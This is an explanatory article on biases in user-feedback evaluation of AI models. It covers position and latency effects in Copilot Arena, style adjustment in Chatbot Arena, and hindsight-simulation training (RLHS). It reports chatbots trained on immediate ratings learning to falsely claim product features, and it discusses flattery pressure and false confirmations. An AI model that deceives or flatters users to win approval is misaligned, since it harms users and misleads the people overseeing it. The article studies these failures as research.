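*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free code editor extension that shows suggestions from two models, one above the other. A programmer accepts the upper one with Tab or the lower one with Shift+Tab, and the extension counts this as a vote. To control for position and speed, it puts the suggestions in random order and waits until both are ready before showing either.

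In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, and 86% of the votes went to the upper suggestion. Programmers took a median of 6 seconds to choose it, so they were probably not pressing Tab by reflex. Showing the suggestions in random order prevents this bias from favouring any model, but real preferences are still harder to detect. For example, a model's suggestion might win 60% of votes if position had no effect. With a position effect of this size, it would win about 90% when shown above the other suggestion and 20% when shown below, or 55% overall. An analysis that ignored position would then need about four times as many votes to detect the preference as it would without the bias.

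Showing both suggestions only when both are ready makes the delays equal, but programmers then have to wait for the slower model. The longer programmers waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. Chi and colleagues therefore paired fast models more often, which reduced the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

They also estimated the effect of each model's latency on the vote. Slower suggestions appeared to do slightly worse, with a coefficient of −0.17 and a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.00. Users saw both suggestions at the same moment, so they could not have been reacting to a difference in speed. The association may be due to chance or to some other difference between the suggestions, but in an ordinary log it could easily have been mistaken for impatience with slow suggestions.

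Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the company's chat application shows both answers as the models write them and adjusts for loading time afterwards. Users of the application tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that they take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Models that reason before answering are slower and sometimes better, so adjusting for loading time may remove part of their real advantage.

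The table shows how some models' ranks depend on the adjustment. Models can share a rank if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Loading time, length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
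| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Adjusting for loading time alone moves Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh, but also adjusting for length and formatting puts it third. Showing the two answers only when both are ready would remove the need to choose an adjustment, but users would have to wait before they could start reading.

### Adjusting for style

A comparison also can't separate what an answer says from how it says it, because both are part of f. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, try to do this statistically. Chatbot Arena is the ranking in which visitors to Arena's website choose between two anonymous models' answers. The researchers add style to the Bradley–Terry model. For length, this gives

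P(a beats b) = σ( β_A − β_B + γz )
z = (length of a − length of b) / (length of a + length of b)

where β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models and γ is the effect of length. Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word answer (z = 0.33) than in a 520-word one (z = 0.02). The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena later added emojis and the emotional tone of answers.

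Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, which can also make it better, so adjusting for length may remove credit for the explanation. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Researchers could show different users longer and shorter versions of an answer with the same content, though such versions are hard to write.

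The right adjustment can also differ between uses. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company stopped adjusting its search ranking for style by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. Arena added a term for each bias and began counting the votes in its rankings in May.

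Arena now has more than 10 million monthly users and has collected over 82 million votes. With that many votes, the overall rankings have little random error, but they can still contain biases that nobody has thought to look for. Developers can also tailor models to voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers had much more access to Arena's data than others, which let them overfit their models to its votes.

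Comparisons take roughly twice as much computing as single answers. Users also have to read more, and some will decline to take part. Scale AI lets users skip a comparison only before either answer appears, so the decision can't depend on how good the answers are. Arena discards comparisons from ordinary chats if the user skips the vote. If people skip mainly when both answers are poor, the remaining votes will contain too little evidence about failures.

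Pairs are harder to use with agents, since two agents can't edit the same files or book the same flight without interfering with each other. Users also usually act on only one of the two answers, so even if they later learn how it turned out, they never learn what the other would have led to.

### Asking after the consequences

Ratings given straight after an answer depend on what the user expects to happen next, and the model can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which asks for ratings after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome. If U is how well things turn out for the user, the two kinds of rating aim to measure

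immediate: E[ U | the user's beliefs after the conversation ]
hindsight: E[ U | an outcome model that has not read the conversation ]

A misleading answer can raise the first quantity by making the user too optimistic, but it cannot raise the second this way because the outcome model never receives the answer.

In the researchers' main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Training data come from the following steps:

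1. The chatbot can see the details of three products, while the shopper has to ask about them.
2. A language model playing the shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
3. In the hindsight version, the simulation then reveals whether the product meets the shopper's requirement.
4. The simulated shopper compares two such experiences and picks the better one. Training uses these choices.

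The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, as the chatbot learned to claim features that products did not have. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true utility. The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

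Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained shopping chatbots. Participants rated their satisfaction twice. Between the two ratings, participants who had bought a product learned whether it met the requirement. They could then keep or return it, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
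| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the chat would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The difference afterwards was large, but the evidence is narrower than the number of participants suggests, because participants used prepared answers in only ten scenarios and pursued requirements set by the researchers. The training feedback came from a language model, so the study shows that people benefited from the resulting chatbot, but not that a company could train one on real people's later ratings.

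Simulated outcomes also depend on the outcome model. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors are harmless in one respect, because the chatbot cannot influence them by misleading the user. But if the outcome model wrongly predicts that a product works well, training can still teach the chatbot to recommend it.

### How much luck matters

Feedback based on real outcomes avoids the outcome model's mistakes, but luck can affect it. In the shopping test, whether a television had 8K resolution didn't depend on luck, but a rating Ben gave the next day would still reflect the expired password.

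Luck would be only a minor obstacle to telling Liang and colleagues' two chatbots apart. Satisfaction ratings given after the outcome differed by 1.06 points between the chatbots, and with the variation seen in the study, about 25 ratings of each would normally be enough to detect this difference. If luck alone decided half of all outcomes, halving the gap to 0.53 points, and ratings varied as much as a scale from 1 to 5 allows, about 220 ratings of each would still be enough. Immediate ratings did not reflect the difference, so collecting more of them would not have revealed it.

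Most updates change a model much less than this, so averaging out luck would often require far larger samples. Later ratings can also be biased if users give the hardest tasks to a particular model, so they work best when models are assigned at random. They are most useful where users can't check an answer at first, as with product advice or a booking, and least useful where the result depends mainly on other things, as with an investment's return over one month.

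Delayed ratings arrive too late for rapid retraining. Fewer people may respond, and those who do may be the ones with the best or worst outcomes. A company could ask a random sample of users and follow up with people who don't reply, but this takes more effort than a thumbs button. Even if everyone responded, the ratings would not protect users whose preferences the model had changed, since they might sincerely approve of the result.

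### Better questions and better records

Asking users why they gave a rating might separate complaints about the code from complaints about the wait. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking for reasons, mainly to learn what different users want, but they did not test whether this improves reward models trained on user feedback. A company could also ask separately about speed and correctness. This would help with users who know the wait annoyed them, but less with users who don't notice that it also affected their view of the content.

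There is little direct evidence on whether separate questions produce better training data than a single thumbs button. A company could test this by randomly giving some users the button and others the separate questions, then delaying answers by a known amount for some people in both groups. It could then check in which group the delay changes ratings of correctness less. Each extra question is likely to reduce the number of replies, so it may be better to ask several questions in a small random sample of conversations than under every answer.

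Software can record many outside causes without asking the user about them. Copilot Arena logs each model's latency, the length and position of each suggestion, the file type and a user ID, and can do so without storing the user's code. An assistant could also log server errors, failed tool calls and the product version. Developers could then exclude ratings affected by a known server fault from training and include measured delays in the baseline.

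The record also has to show what caused an error, so that the company can tell Ben's expired password from a bug in the code. The cause can be hard to identify. For example, Arena's Agent Mode ranking is meant to count failed commands only when the agent is at fault. Until October 2026, Arena used simple rules to decide this, but they sometimes treated correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that other commands had hidden. Arena now uses a language model to judge each command's purpose, its result and the cause of any error.

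The old score also measured how quickly agents recovered from errors, so it covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong and gave no credit to a model that made no errors. The new score counts failures per command, which changed many models' rankings. It is a clearly better measure, but it isn't evidence that training on such records produces better models. Testing this would require training two models on the same feedback, one with the records and one without, and comparing them on tasks with known results.

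### Using feedback only for monitoring

A company could also stop training on user reactions and use them only to notice problems. This goes further than Meta, which kept two predictors of user behaviour for ranking candidate answers. Dropping reactions from training would remove the model's reward for influencing its raters. It would also keep the reactions more useful as a warning, because a sudden rise in thumbs-up is easier to interpret if training never rewards them.

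Monitoring still leaves some pressure towards flattery if the company also uses the signals to choose which version to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If five versions have approval rates that vary at random around the same mean, the highest rate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above that mean. This pressure is weaker than in training, where a model can adjust to thousands of ratings.

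A company that never trains on user feedback gives up what users learn after they get an answer, such as whether code works in their own project. It may repeat the same mistakes in uncommon programming languages or unusual jobs, where it has few annotators. Paid experts can replace some of the missing knowledge, but they are expensive.

A company can still get much of the information in user feedback without using reactions as rewards. It can train on new prompts from real conversations, as Meta did with good results, and have other people or automatic tests judge the answers. It can also use complaints to find failures, then reproduce them and write tests for them. A user's reaction then determines which cases the company investigates, but not which answer the model learns to give.

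Investigating user complaints works well for crashes, which users report and engineers can reproduce, but badly for flattery and false confirmations, because satisfied users don't complain. To find those, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of conversations that received praise or no feedback. They would need access to the tool logs, since a false confirmation can look like good service in the chat alone.
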